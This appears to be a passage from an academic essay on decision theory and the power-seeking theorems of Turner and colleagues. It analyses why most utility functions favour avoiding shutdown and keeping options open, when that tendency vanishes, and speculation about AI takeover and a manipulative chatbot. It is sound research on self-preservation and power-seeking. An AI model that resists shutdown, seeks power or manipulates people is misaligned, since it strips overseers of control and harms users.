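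Suppose an apple is worth 1 to a man and a cherry 0, and he prefers a certain banana to a coin toss between an apple and a cherry. A banana must then be worth more than 0.5 to him. He is next offered a choice between a 50 per cent chance of a banana and a 25 per cent chance of an apple, with a cherry otherwise in both cases, and he chooses the chance of an apple. Half the value of a banana must then be less than 0.25, so a banana must be worth less than 0.5. No utility function over the three fruits fits both choices. They violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with each option mixed half and half with a cherry.

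The contradiction arises only if the cherry is the same outcome in both choices. The man might explain that he would regret getting a cherry after turning down a guaranteed banana, whereas in the second choice he had no guaranteed fruit to turn down. Suppose the regretted cherry is worth −0.5 and a banana is worth 0.4. The coin toss is now worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25, less than the banana. In the second choice, the chance of a banana is worth 0.2 and the chance of an apple is worth 0.25, so both of his choices maximise expected utility.

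A gamble designed by the economist Maurice Allais raises the same difficulty, and many theorists have responded by redescribing its outcomes. Faria da Costa argues against using this as a general solution to such cases. The objection is serious, because a theorist who divides outcomes finely enough can account for any choice between gambles. If each outcome records which gamble produced it, we can assign the same utility to every outcome of a gamble, and that number is then the gamble's expected utility, whatever the probabilities. We can therefore make the expected utilities match any ranking of the gambles. If outcomes also record which gamble the person rejected, we can account for even circular choices.

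Formally, the axioms still apply, since they cover all possible gambles over the finer outcomes. But these include gambles that nobody could offer, such as a coin toss between an apple and a cherry accompanied by regret over a banana that was never available. Dreier's non-practical preferences have a precedent in the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory. Filipović points out that it uses acts that have the same outcome whatever the world is like, although people can rarely choose such an act. The axioms therefore constrain actual choices when the same outcome occurs in more than one of them, and whether it does depends on what we count as the same outcome.

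### Rewriting moral theories as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers have a similar project. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Many people object that it is wrong to break a promise or convict an innocent person, even to produce a better result. In 1993, Dreier described a simple way to turn such an objector into a consequentialist, which is to include in the consequences whatever the objector's theory treats as morally relevant. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, no amount of any other good can outweigh its badness.

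Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that for any plausible non-consequentialist theory, outcomes can be ranked so that choosing the best one gives the same verdicts about which acts are right. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, had earlier asked whether a moral theory can be represented through the expected value of acts. This question closely resembles the one that von Neumann and Morgenstern answered for preferences.

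Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the project has limits. He makes the task as easy as he can for the consequentialist by treating an outcome as an entire possible world and assuming that each act leads to exactly one, so probabilities play no part. A moral theory is a rule that says, for any person and any finite set of available worlds, which ones that person may choose. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds ranks the permitted ones best for every person and every such set.

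Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions. The theory must permit the same worlds whoever is choosing. It must always permit at least one. And if it permits x and forbids y when both are available, it must never permit y in any other situation where x is available. Each condition rules out some familiar moral theories.

Some people believe that you must not violate anyone's rights, even to prevent someone else from committing more violations. On this view, if only you violate a right in one world and only I do in another, you ought to choose the second world and I ought to choose the first, so what is permitted depends on who chooses. Other people believe that violating a right is always wrong and that a person sometimes cannot avoid violating one, in which case their theory permits nothing.

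The third condition excludes theories that require only a good enough result. Suppose an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best one available. With worlds of 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the theory permits 100 and forbids 80. If a world of 60 replaces the world of 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the theory permits both 100 and 80. No fixed ranking can place 80 below 100 in one choice and level with it in another.

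A consequentialist could answer that 80 units when 120 were available is a different outcome from 80 units when they were not. Brown anticipates this reply, which divides outcomes in the same way as the banana example. He also considers making the ranking relative to the person choosing, so that my violating a right is worse from my point of view and your violating one is worse from yours. He objects that too many rankings would then fit the same verdicts. Nobody has to choose between a world as ranked from my point of view and a world as ranked from yours, so we could move one above the other without changing any verdict. Brown argues that there would then be no single ranking that everyone ought to follow, and so nothing that deserves to be called *the* good.

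That objection depends on requiring a single ranking. If a consequentialist wants only some ranking that reproduces a theory's verdicts, and lets it depend on both the person and the available options, the ranking can give 1 to every permitted option and 0 to every forbidden one. This works for any theory that always permits something, so the only exceptions are theories with moral dilemmas, where every option is wrong. Brown argues that consequentialists can't include dilemmas by saying that when neither of two worlds is at least as good as the other, neither is best and choosing either is wrong. An option that no other option beats is one of the best, he replies, so a consequentialist must permit it. His example is a guide who promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is not more impressive than the cathedral,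 only incomparable with it, the guide has kept the promise.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) sets a higher standard by requiring the rewritten theory to be a substantive form of consequentialism as well as to match the original theory's verdicts. It concludes that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics cannot be rewritten to meet it. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a rewriting has to achieve, since it is easy to produce a ranking that only records another theory's verdicts.

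Brown requires only that the consequentialist version of a theory give the same verdicts as the original. He says that consequentialism, as he defines it, does not claim that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. He also considers the objection that a consequentialist copy of a theory is still a different theory, just as your red house is still red if you hire someone to paint it blue and they build a blue replica next door. He answers by letting "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise. If the original theory meets his conditions, it then implies that there is such a thing, but implies nothing about why people should act as they do.

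Suppose someone returns a borrowed book because she promised to. A ranking that puts worlds with broken promises below all others correctly implies that she should return the book, and it predicts that she will. This does not show that she is trying to bring about a world with fewer broken promises. If she were, she might break her own promise to stop two other people from breaking theirs, and she would refuse to do that. We can change the ranking to count only her own broken promises, so that it fits this refusal too. The new ranking would fit equally well if she returned the book out of habit or fear of a fine.

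## Why most utility functions over outcomes favour keeping options open

It is easy to write a utility function that fits what someone has already done. We can also draw a utility function at random and work out which behaviour it makes optimal. If the function scores only outcomes, an act that leaves many outcomes within reach is more likely to allow the best one than an act that leaves a single outcome.

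### The odds in the screen example

In the three-step screen example, ON leaves two possible final screens, the digits 0 and 1, while OFF leaves only a blank one. Suppose we draw a utility for each of the three screens independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each screen is then equally likely to have the highest utility, so OFF is the best first move with probability 1/3. If we instead draw a utility for each whole screen record, ON leads to four possible records and OFF to one, so OFF is best with probability 1/5.

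The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, but a uniform draw between 0 and 1 makes the arithmetic easy to check. If the blank screen gets utility x, both digits get less than x with probability x², which averages 1/3 over all values of x. With four rival records, the probability is x⁴, which averages 1/5. Even a blank screen with utility 0.9 beats two rivals only 81 per cent of the time, and four rivals only 66 per cent.

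Chess programmers came across a similar effect by accident. A traditional chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach by estimating who is winning. Programmers replaced those estimates with random numbers and made two versions of the program play each other. The version that looked further ahead consistently won, by choosing moves that left its pieces more legal moves later. Beal and Smith, who described the effect, traced it to a correlation between having many moves available and having a winning one. The highest of many random scores usually lies in the branch with the most positions, so the program gained mobility even though its scores did not measure it.

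### Swapping the values of outcomes

The figure of 1/3 depends on drawing every utility from the same distribution. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives an argument that doesn't require drawing utilities at random. It starts from one utility function and compares it with its permuted variants, which assign the same numbers to the outcomes in a different order.

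Take a function that gives the final screens the utilities 10, 5 and 0. It has six variants, counting itself.

| Blank | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | OFF |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | OFF |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | ON |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | ON |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | ON |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | ON |

Each variant that favours OFF can be turned into two that favour ON. Swapping the values of the blank and the digit 0 turns the first row into the third, and swapping the values of the blank and the digit 1 turns it into the fourth. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fifth and sixth. These four variants are all different, because the digit worth 10 shows which swap produced each one, and repeating that swap restores the original.

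The result does not depend on the numbers 10, 5 and 0. Whenever shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to n others, each function that strictly favours shutdown yields n different functions that strictly favour staying on. Ties can make both moves optimal in some variants, so staying on is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of them. With five screen records of different value, there are 120 variants, of which 96 favour ON and 24 favour OFF. If every variant is equally likely, as it is when we draw utilities independently from one distribution, the probability is 4/5 that ON is favoured and 1/5 that OFF is.

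### The theorem for state-based reward

Turner and colleagues prove their results for a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states and actions, and a fixed probability of moving between any two states under each action. They attach a reward to each state. Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, so only the states it settles in matter.

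Each policy then gives a list of the shares of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The agent's average reward is the sum of each share multiplied by that state's reward. Suppose the screen example runs forever and the agent can choose a digit at every step. With the states ordered as blank, 0, 1, switching off gives (1, 0, 0), holding 0 gives (0, 1, 0), and holding 1 gives (0, 0, 1). Alternating between the digits gives (0, ½, ½), which never has a higher average reward than holding the better digit.

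A set of such lists contains a copy of another set if some swap of pairs of states turns every list in the second set into a list in the first. Swapping the blank with the digit 0 turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), so the options after ON contain a copy of the options after OFF. The reverse is false, because OFF has only one option and ON has more.

Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run options available from the same starting state, where D contains a copy of D′. Suppose the agent's remaining options share no states with D or D′, ignoring options that are never strictly best for any reward function. Then, by the theorem, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal option for most reward functions.

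Here, "most" means that among the permuted variants of any reward function, or of any probability distribution over reward functions, D is more likely than D′ to contain an optimal option under at least as many variants as the reverse. This allows a tie, with exactly half the variants favouring each side. If D has an option outside its copy of D′ that is strictly best for some reward function, the same statement with D and D′ swapped is false.

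Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. They first show that optimal agents tend not to settle in any particular state if they could settle in another. Such agents may still pass through the state, as a robot may cross the centre of a room without stopping there for good. But an agent that enters a terminal state cannot settle anywhere else, so an agent that settles elsewhere must never have entered it. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, including functions unrelated to the game's score.

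An agent that discounts later rewards has less reason to keep its options open. Suppose that after ON the screen is lit but empty for one step, after which the agent can hold either digit forever. We draw rewards between 0 and 1 for the blank screen, the lit empty screen and the two digits. With a discount factor of γ, OFF is then better if

blank > (1 − γ) · lit empty screen + γ · better digit.

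The lit empty screen is worth 1/2 on average and the better of the two digits 2/3, so OFF is best with probability 1/2 − γ/6. This probability is 1/2 at γ = 0, when the agent cares only about the next step. It falls to 35 per cent at γ = 0.9 and approaches 1/3 as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues also have a result for every discount rate, but it requires everything that can follow one action, including the early steps, to contain a copy of everything that can follow the other. They describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

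### What the formal measure of power captures

Turner and colleagues measure the power in their title by averaging, over reward functions, how well the agent could do from a given state. They write this measure as POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can obtain from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

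When each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a switched-off screen has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of the one state available. A lit empty screen has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can choose between two states and 2/3 is the average of the higher of two draws. One action seeks power relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. ON therefore seeks power relative to OFF, but not vice versa.

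How states rank by POWER depends on which reward functions we average over. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to the blank screen and 0 to everything else, the blank screen has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across permuted variants again, this time permuting the distribution over reward functions, and prove that states with more options have at least as much POWER for most distributions.

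Optimal agents do not seek power by definition, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. In a small environment with uniformly random rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. When a fork leads to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other, the action more likely to be optimal does tend to be the one with more POWER. They think such forks are fairly common when actions are irreversible, as shutdown is.

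Bostrom's list of instrumental values included resources, but the theorems alone do not show that resources are instrumentally valuable. Turner expected that money and social influence would eventually turn out to be forms of POWER, but acknowledged that his results did not prove this.

### From states to observation histories

Turner later extended the argument to agents that cannot see the full state of the world. He concluded that the theorems require only a finite set of lotteries over outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility. The environment need not be a Markov decision process, and an outcome can be a complete observation history.

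His example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels through a camera for 50 steps. Each action flips one pixel. If the agent flips the first pixel at step 1, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what the camera shows. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control for the remaining 49 steps, with 10,000 choices at each. Different flips produce different next images, so the agent can bring about 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, observation histories, compared with one if it dies.

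The swapping argument then works as it did for the screen. We can swap the value of the death history with the value of any of the 10¹⁹⁶ others, so flipping the second pixel is optimal for at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 variants of any utility function over observation histories.

Losing only some control has a similar effect. Suppose one first action leaves the agent able to flip only two of the pixels, while another leaves it able to flip any of them. The restricted agent can bring about 2⁴⁹ histories, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. The unrestricted agent's set of histories contains about 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that smaller set, and we can swap the values of the smaller set with those of any copy. The odds against accepting the restriction are therefore at least 10¹⁸¹ to one across the variants.

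Turner then compared the two kinds of outcome-based utility in a smaller version with four pixels and 50 steps. An agent that stays alive in this version can bring about 4⁴⁹ observation histories, about 3 × 10²⁹. For a state-based reward, he let the observation include the time and whether the agent was alive, and made the last image persist forever, so the average reward per step depends only on that image. Turner counted 16 possible last images for the living agent, one for each way to colour four pixels black or white, which would make survival optimal for at least 16/17 of the variants.

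This count is too high if each action flips exactly one pixel, as the example specifies. After 50 flips, the image must differ from the starting image in an even number of pixels, because flipping a pixel twice restores it. Only 8 of the 16 images meet that condition, and the agent can reach all 8 after surviving the first step, so the correct fraction is 8/9. The error does not affect the observation histories, since each flip still produces a distinct next image, and the contrast between 8 to one and 10²⁹ to one still holds.

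Turner rated the tendency to keep options open as strong for utility functions over observation histories and moderate for state-based reward. The screen example gives the same order on a smaller scale. He found no such tendency for utility functions over action histories, where an agent that switches off has as many possible histories as one that stays on.

### Where the counting argument needs help

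The argument assumes that the agent can choose among the extra outcomes. Suppose the screen is faulty, so that after ON it finishes on 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent presses. Two final screens are still possible after ON, but the agent's only option is a coin toss between them. Swapping outcomes cannot turn a guaranteed blank screen into a coin toss, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other.

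The tendency can then reverse. If the three screens are assigned the values 10, 10 and 0, the blank is worth 10 in two of the three variants, where OFF beats ON, a coin toss worth 5. ON is better only in the variant where the blank is worth 0. Turner accepted this limit when a reader raised a similar case. The limit fits the idea of power well enough, because an agent that cannot steer what happens after ON gains no control by choosing it. But irregular chance can break the required symmetry even when the agent has some control, and Turner and colleagues left cases of "almost similar" options to future work.

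The theorems also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, as if it knew how its environment works. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but the existence of that policy hardly gives you the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go to one of two rooms. The left room has two exits, and half of the available actions lead to each. The right room has three exits, but two of them open only for a single action each, out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. An agent that knows which actions open the exits has more options in the right room, but one that has to learn by trying things will probably never find the two hidden exits, so it has more options in the left room.

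A third difficulty is that the argument counts all variants equally. The paper acknowledges that people who build AI systems try to choose good reward functions, but adds that it may be hard to find variants that do not reward harmful power-seeking. We could also give more weight to simpler functions, for instance by halving a function's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Shah suggested that the tendency would survive this, since swapping two outcomes makes a function only slightly more complicated. Another researcher replied that it takes about log₂ N bits to specify which of N swaps to make. Each of the N variants then gets at most about 1/N of the original's weight, so together they need not outweigh the original. Shah withdrew the argument, though he still thought that similar results would probably hold in practice.

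### Agents that do not maximise

Real trained systems are rarely optimal, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that they are. It covers any procedure that takes an adjustable input, such as a utility function, and gives a probability for each outcome. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some swap in the input makes B more likely than A whenever the original input made A more likely than B. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same input, then at least n times as many variants of the input favour B as favour A.

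The 2021 paper raised the question of whether more swaps meant a stronger tendency, and this theorem shows that they do. It also covers several ways of choosing badly. The table applies four rules to the six variants of the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in the screen example.

| How the agent picks a final screen | ON more likely | OFF more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best screen | 4 | 2 | 0 |
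| The worst screen | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Any screen, with probability proportional to e to the power of its utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among screens worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that always seeks the worst outcome also tends to stay on, because the worst outcome is more likely to be one of the two digits than the blank. Under the third rule, the agent sometimes makes mistakes, so even when the blank is worth 10, it finishes on a digit about 0.7 per cent of the time. Under the fourth rule, the agent accepts any outcome that is good enough. It never favours OFF, because whenever the blank is worth at least 3, there is an equally acceptable digit.

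An agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three final screens at random still stays on with probability 2/3. Pressing keys at random, by contrast, gives OFF half the time at step 1. Turner and Tadepalli liken this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always picks OFF, because that agent is not retargetable.

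*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* analyses *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about collecting treasure from a network of rooms. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that maximises the reward of the screen at step 1,000 leaves the first room for most reward functions. Whether a trained agent leaves depends on the training method. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not explore well enough to find the way out, so rewarding it for items in other rooms does not make it leave.

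Now suppose a method can explore three more rooms and reach a sword, and the reward is a fixed number of points for each item held at the end. If the agent stays in the first room, which has a key, then the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values makes the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli argue from this that better training methods are usually more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train agents for many different tasks. They worked this out on paper for one game and did not train agents to test it. They present its extension to advanced AI as speculation.

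Turner drew bolder conclusions in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He took the two sets of theorems to show that instrumental convergence holds under reasonably broad conditions, and he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. That prediction goes well beyond the mathematics. Turner and colleagues had warned in 2021 that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems tell us about the risk of human extinction.

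By May 2023, Turner had become much more sceptical himself. He still considered the result about observation histories correct but thought it had almost no practical bearing on AI safety. He wrote that real policies are not optimal and that a reward function is not a goal the trained system adopts. It usually serves to determine how training changes the system's network. The 2022 paper is less exposed to this objection because its result concerns only how behaviour changes when the reward changes, whatever the system ends up wanting. The result still requires that change to redirect the system from one outcome to another, and the paper lists agents that can be retargeted only over their actions among the less worrying cases.

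## Why that tendency vanishes when utility depends on the agent's own actions

In Turner's camera example, an agent has good reason not to flip the pixel that kills it, because death leaves one possible observation history and survival leaves an enormous number. All the runs after death count as one outcome because they look the same through the camera. But the dead agent keeps flipping pixels, even though the flips no longer affect the picture. Turner showed that the tendency to stay alive disappears if a utility function can score each action-observation history separately, even those that differ only in these flips.

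### The proof

In the four-pixel version, the agent chooses one of four actions at each of 50 steps. The world is deterministic, so the actions fix what the agent observes, and each sequence of 50 actions produces exactly one history. After any first action, 49 choices remain, which gives 4⁴⁹ histories (about 3 × 10²⁹), whether the agent is alive or dead. In general, with k actions at each of T steps, every first action leads to kᵀ⁻¹ histories. The tree of possible histories is regular, meaning that it splits into the same number of branches at every point and all its branches have the same length.

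The three-step screen example has a smaller tree of the same kind, with four action sequences after OFF and four after ON. We can therefore match each OFF sequence to the ON sequence with the same later key presses. Swapping the utilities within each matched pair gives a permuted variant of the original function.

| Action sequence | Original utility | Utility after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| OFF-0-0 | 3 | 6 |
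| OFF-0-1 | 8 | 2 |
| OFF-1-0 | 5 | 7 |
| OFF-1-1 | 1 | 4 |
| ON-0-0 | 6 | 3 |
| ON-0-1 | 2 | 8 |
| ON-1-0 | 7 | 5 |
| ON-1-1 | 4 | 1 |

Under the original function, OFF is the best first move because OFF-0-1 is worth 8. After the swap, ON-0-1 is worth 8, so ON is the best first move. A function strictly favours OFF when its highest utility among the OFF sequences exceeds its highest utility among the ON sequences. The swap exchanges those two maxima, so it turns every function that strictly favours OFF into one that strictly favours ON, and vice versa.

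Applying the swap twice restores the original function, so no two functions share a partner. Therefore, among the permuted variants of any function, exactly as many strictly favour OFF as strictly favour ON. The eight different values in the table have 40,320 permutations, of which 20,160 favour each first move. If we draw the eight utilities independently from one continuous distribution, each sequence is equally likely to be the best, and OFF is the best first move with probability 1/2, compared with 1/5 for a utility function over screen records.

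The theorem of Turner and colleagues gives the same result. With outcome-based utility, only the options after ON contained a copy of the options after OFF, but when utility depends on the agent's actions, each set contains a copy of the other. Each first move is therefore optimal for at least as many variants as the other, so both are optimal for the same number.

One outcome-based function gives 1 to the screen record 01 and 0 to everything else. Written as a function over action sequences, it gives 1 to ON-0-1. The swap turns it into a function that gives 1 to OFF-0-1, so an agent with that function prefers to switch the screen off and then press the 0 and 1 keys, which do nothing. No outcome-based function can represent this preference. The even split therefore depends on giving functions that rank useless key presses the same weight as functions that rank what the screen shows.

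### Random twitching

Turner summed up the result by saying that optimal behaviour for a random function of this kind will "tend to look like random twitching". The swap works after every history as well as at the first step, because the available actions always lead to equally many continuations. Each of the eight sequences in the screen example is therefore best with probability 1/8. To an observer who does not know the utility function, the agent's three choices look like three tosses of a fair coin, and knowing that the best sequence starts with OFF-1 does not help predict whether it ends with 0 or 1.

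The pattern is just as hard to find in a longer run. Over 50 steps, the four-pixel agent has 4⁵⁰ possible action sequences, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The chance that the best one flips the same pixel every time is about 3 in 10³⁰.

The agent does not act at random, however, since it would carry out the same sequence every time, and anyone who knew its utility function could predict every flip. Unlike Shah's twitching robot, which had no goal, this agent may have compared 10³⁰ histories without a mistake and picked the best. Its behaviour does not reveal this skill, because its utility function contains no regularity for the behaviour to reflect.

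### When the record ends at shutdown

In this proof, OFF removes the agent's influence over the screen, but the agent keeps choosing actions and each choice enters the record. This is unlike shutting down a real machine, which usually does nothing without power.

If the record ends as soon as the agent picks OFF, there are five histories, one after OFF and four after ON, and OFF is the best first move with probability 1/5. Utility can still depend on every action, but there are no actions after shutdown. If the record includes one key press after OFF and then stops, the probability lies in between.

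| What enters the record after OFF | Histories after OFF | Histories after ON | Probability that OFF is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two key presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| One key press | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |

The choice between these rules matters far more in a longer run. With two actions at each of 50 steps, OFF is best with probability 1/2 if the useless presses after shutdown count, but with probability 1/(1 + 2⁴⁹), or about 2 in 10¹⁵, if the record ends at shutdown.

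The result also requires the agent to have the same number of actions in every branch. If a third key becomes available while the screen is on, ON leads to nine sequences and OFF to four, so OFF is best with probability 4/13, about 31 per cent. Turner's proof rules this out by assuming that the agent has the same set of actions at every step.

A reader of Turner's work brought up a sales chatbot for which the state of the world is all the text that it and the customer have written. The customer may close the browser window at any time. If messages the chatbot sends afterwards still count as part of the text, losing the customer leaves it with as many possible continuations as before. Turner agreed that most goals defined over that text would not favour any particular kind of message. The reader objected that a very capable chatbot rewarded for the customer's money might still manipulate people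 and seize resources. Turner replied that this might be true of that reward, but that the thesis concerns most rewards.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also allows utility to depend on the agent's own choices, and he finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices later. He imagines an agent called Sia, who each day can take that day's prize or wait for the next one, and the game ends when she takes a prize. With five prizes and no way of refusing the last, there are five plans, and only one of them takes the first prize. If Sia's desires are random, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This is compatible with Turner's result because taking a prize ends her record, just as OFF does in the last row of the table, so the branch where she waits contains more plans.

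Gallow points out that a bias towards more choices need not protect the agent's life. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if Sia's desires are random, she will usually prefer roulette.

### When one branch is noisier than another

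Turner proved his result for a deterministic world. He expected no interesting instrumental convergence in a world with chance either, but noted that the answer depends on the details of the randomness, which he did not work out.

The proof still works with some kinds of randomness. For example, if the same coin toss follows every action in both branches, we can match each OFF history to an ON history with the same probability and swap their utilities. The proof fails when one branch is more random than the other.

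The following small example is not Turner's. We shorten the screen example to two steps and make the screen faulty. After OFF, the screen stays blank and the agent presses 0 or 1. After ON, the agent also presses 0 or 1, but a fair coin then decides which digit the screen shows. This gives two histories after OFF, one for each press, and four after ON, because each press can produce either digit. We draw each history's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

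OFF is worth the better of two random numbers. After ON, each press is worth the average of two random numbers, and the agent picks the press with the better average. Averages cluster around 1/2, so the better of two averages is usually lower than the better of two single numbers.

To find the exact probability, let G(v) be the probability that the average of two uniform numbers is at most v. It equals 2v² when v is at most 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − v)² when v is larger. Both averages are at most v with probability G(v)². The better of two single numbers has density 2v, so

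P(OFF is best) = ∫₀¹ 2v · G(v)² dv = 1/48 + 137/240 = 71/120 ≈ 0.59.

The quiet branch is more likely to be best even though it contains half as many histories. Extra histories do not give the agent more options if a coin flip determines which one occurs.

The preference for the quiet branch grows with the number of choices. If four action sequences remain in each branch instead of two, and the coin still decides only the last observation, the quiet branch is best with probability 0.69. This probability approaches 1 as the number of sequences grows, because the quiet branch will almost certainly contain a sequence worth nearly 1, while a sequence in the noisy branch is worth that much only if both of its possible results are. This fits poorly with Turner's expectation that chance would produce nothing interesting.

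The preference depends on what the agent observes and how the utilities are distributed. If the agent sees how the coin landed before it presses a key, it can choose the better press for either digit, and the probability that the two-history quiet branch is best falls from 71/120 (about 0.59) to 19/36 (about 0.53). If we instead draw the utilities from an exponential distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the rest, the original 0.59 falls to just under 0.50.

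Gallow proves a more general version for utilities drawn independently from one normal distribution. With two acts, each is equally likely to be better, however much either leaves to chance. With three or more, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be the best. He measures an act's predictability by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results, so a certain result scores 1 and a fair coin toss about 0.71. In his example with three acts, the probabilities of being best are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. A more predictable act has a wider range of possible expected utilities, which makes it more likely to be the best, and also the worst.

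The faulty screen example is consistent with this result. Any one press after OFF beats any one press after ON with probability 1/2. The difference appears only because the agent can pick the best of several presses.

Chance therefore creates a tendency even for action-history utility, such as the bias towards OFF in the faulty screen, but it does not match Bostrom's list. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, and keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

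### Writing the agent's actions into its observations

Turner observed that we can turn any action-history utility into a function over observation histories by including the agent's latest action in its next observation. Suppose a line at the bottom of the screen lists every key pressed, even when the rest of the screen is blank. There are now eight possible screen records, one for each action sequence, instead of five. A utility function over these records can express anything that a function over action sequences can. If we draw a utility for each record at random, OFF is best with probability 1/2, even though the function depends only on what the screen shows.

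In *MDPs are not subjective* (MDPs are Markov decision processes), Turner quotes a critic who gives a similar example. A student keeps a blog, which nobody reads, describing every action she takes. If the state of the world includes the blog, no two courses of action lead to the same state. The possible states then form a regular tree, and all of them give the student equal power on Turner's measure.

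An unread blog should not make anyone less interested in money. A reader pressed Turner on this point, arguing that adding a log that affects nothing cannot make the instrumental convergence thesis stop applying to an environment. Turner replied that the log does not change the behaviour of an agent whose goals ignore it. Suppose we draw a utility for each of the five original screen records and then add the line of small print. Each utility function gives the same value to any two records that differ only in the small print, so OFF is still best with probability 1/5. The probability becomes 1/2 only if we draw new functions that also depend on the small print.

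In an intermediate case, an agent's utility is the sum of two parts, one for what the main screen shows and one for the keys listed in the small print. We draw a number between 0 and 1 for each of the five main screen records and for each of the eight key sequences. After ON, each of the four options is worth the sum of its own two numbers. After OFF, all four options share the number for a blank screen, so the agent can only choose the best of the four key sequences. The probability that OFF is best works out to 0.39, and it gets closer to 0.2 as the small print is given less weight.

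For the tendency to vanish, the log of the agent's actions has to keep running whatever happens to the agent. Turner described a log as supernatural if it still records an agent's choices after the agent has been blown up. A security camera cannot do this, because a destroyed robot makes no more choices. One reader suggested locking the robot in a box instead. The robot can no longer affect anything outside, but it can still move its arms, and under a utility function that scores those movements, it has as many options inside the box as outside.

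Some worlds record an agent's actions without anyone adding a log. Turner noted that a time-reversible world that the agent can observe completely is essentially equivalent to the case of action-history utility. A world is time-reversible if each state could have come from only one earlier state. If different actions also lead to different states, no two courses of action end in the same state, so the final state determines everything the agent did. Turner's camera world is not like this, since flipping the second pixel and then the third gives the same picture as flipping them in the other order.

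Suppose each key press also prints a mark on a roll of paper inside the keyboard. OFF-0-1 and OFF-1-0 then end with the same blank screen but different marks on the paper. If the agent can see the roll, there are eight final states, four after OFF and four after ON, so OFF is best with probability 1/2 even if the utility function scores only the final state. If the agent sees only the screen and its utility depends only on what it sees, the marks make no difference and OFF is again best with probability 1/5. Turner therefore added that reversibility removes the tendency only if the agent can observe everything.

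### Chess with a one-move search

A commenter on Turner's result compared it with chess programs that score positions at random. Beal and Smith (1994) found that such a program plays random moves if it looks only one move ahead. The commenter likened the one-move search to utility over action-observation histories, a two-move search to state-based reward, and the deepest possible search to utility over observation histories. In both cases, the tendency to keep options open grows in that order.

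The one-move search program gives each legal move one random score, so it is equally likely to choose any of them, just as every first action is equally likely to be best for a random action-history utility. But the program chooses this way because it ignores what happens after its move, whereas the agent in Turner's proof considers every history to the end. Looking ahead doesn't help the agent find a more flexible move, because all its moves lead to equally many histories.

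Chess would be the same if each player always had exactly 30 legal moves and no two sequences of moves led to the same position. Random scores would then give no reason to prefer one opening move to another, however far the program looked ahead. In real chess, the number of legal moves varies between positions, so a deeper search with random scores can favour some moves over others.

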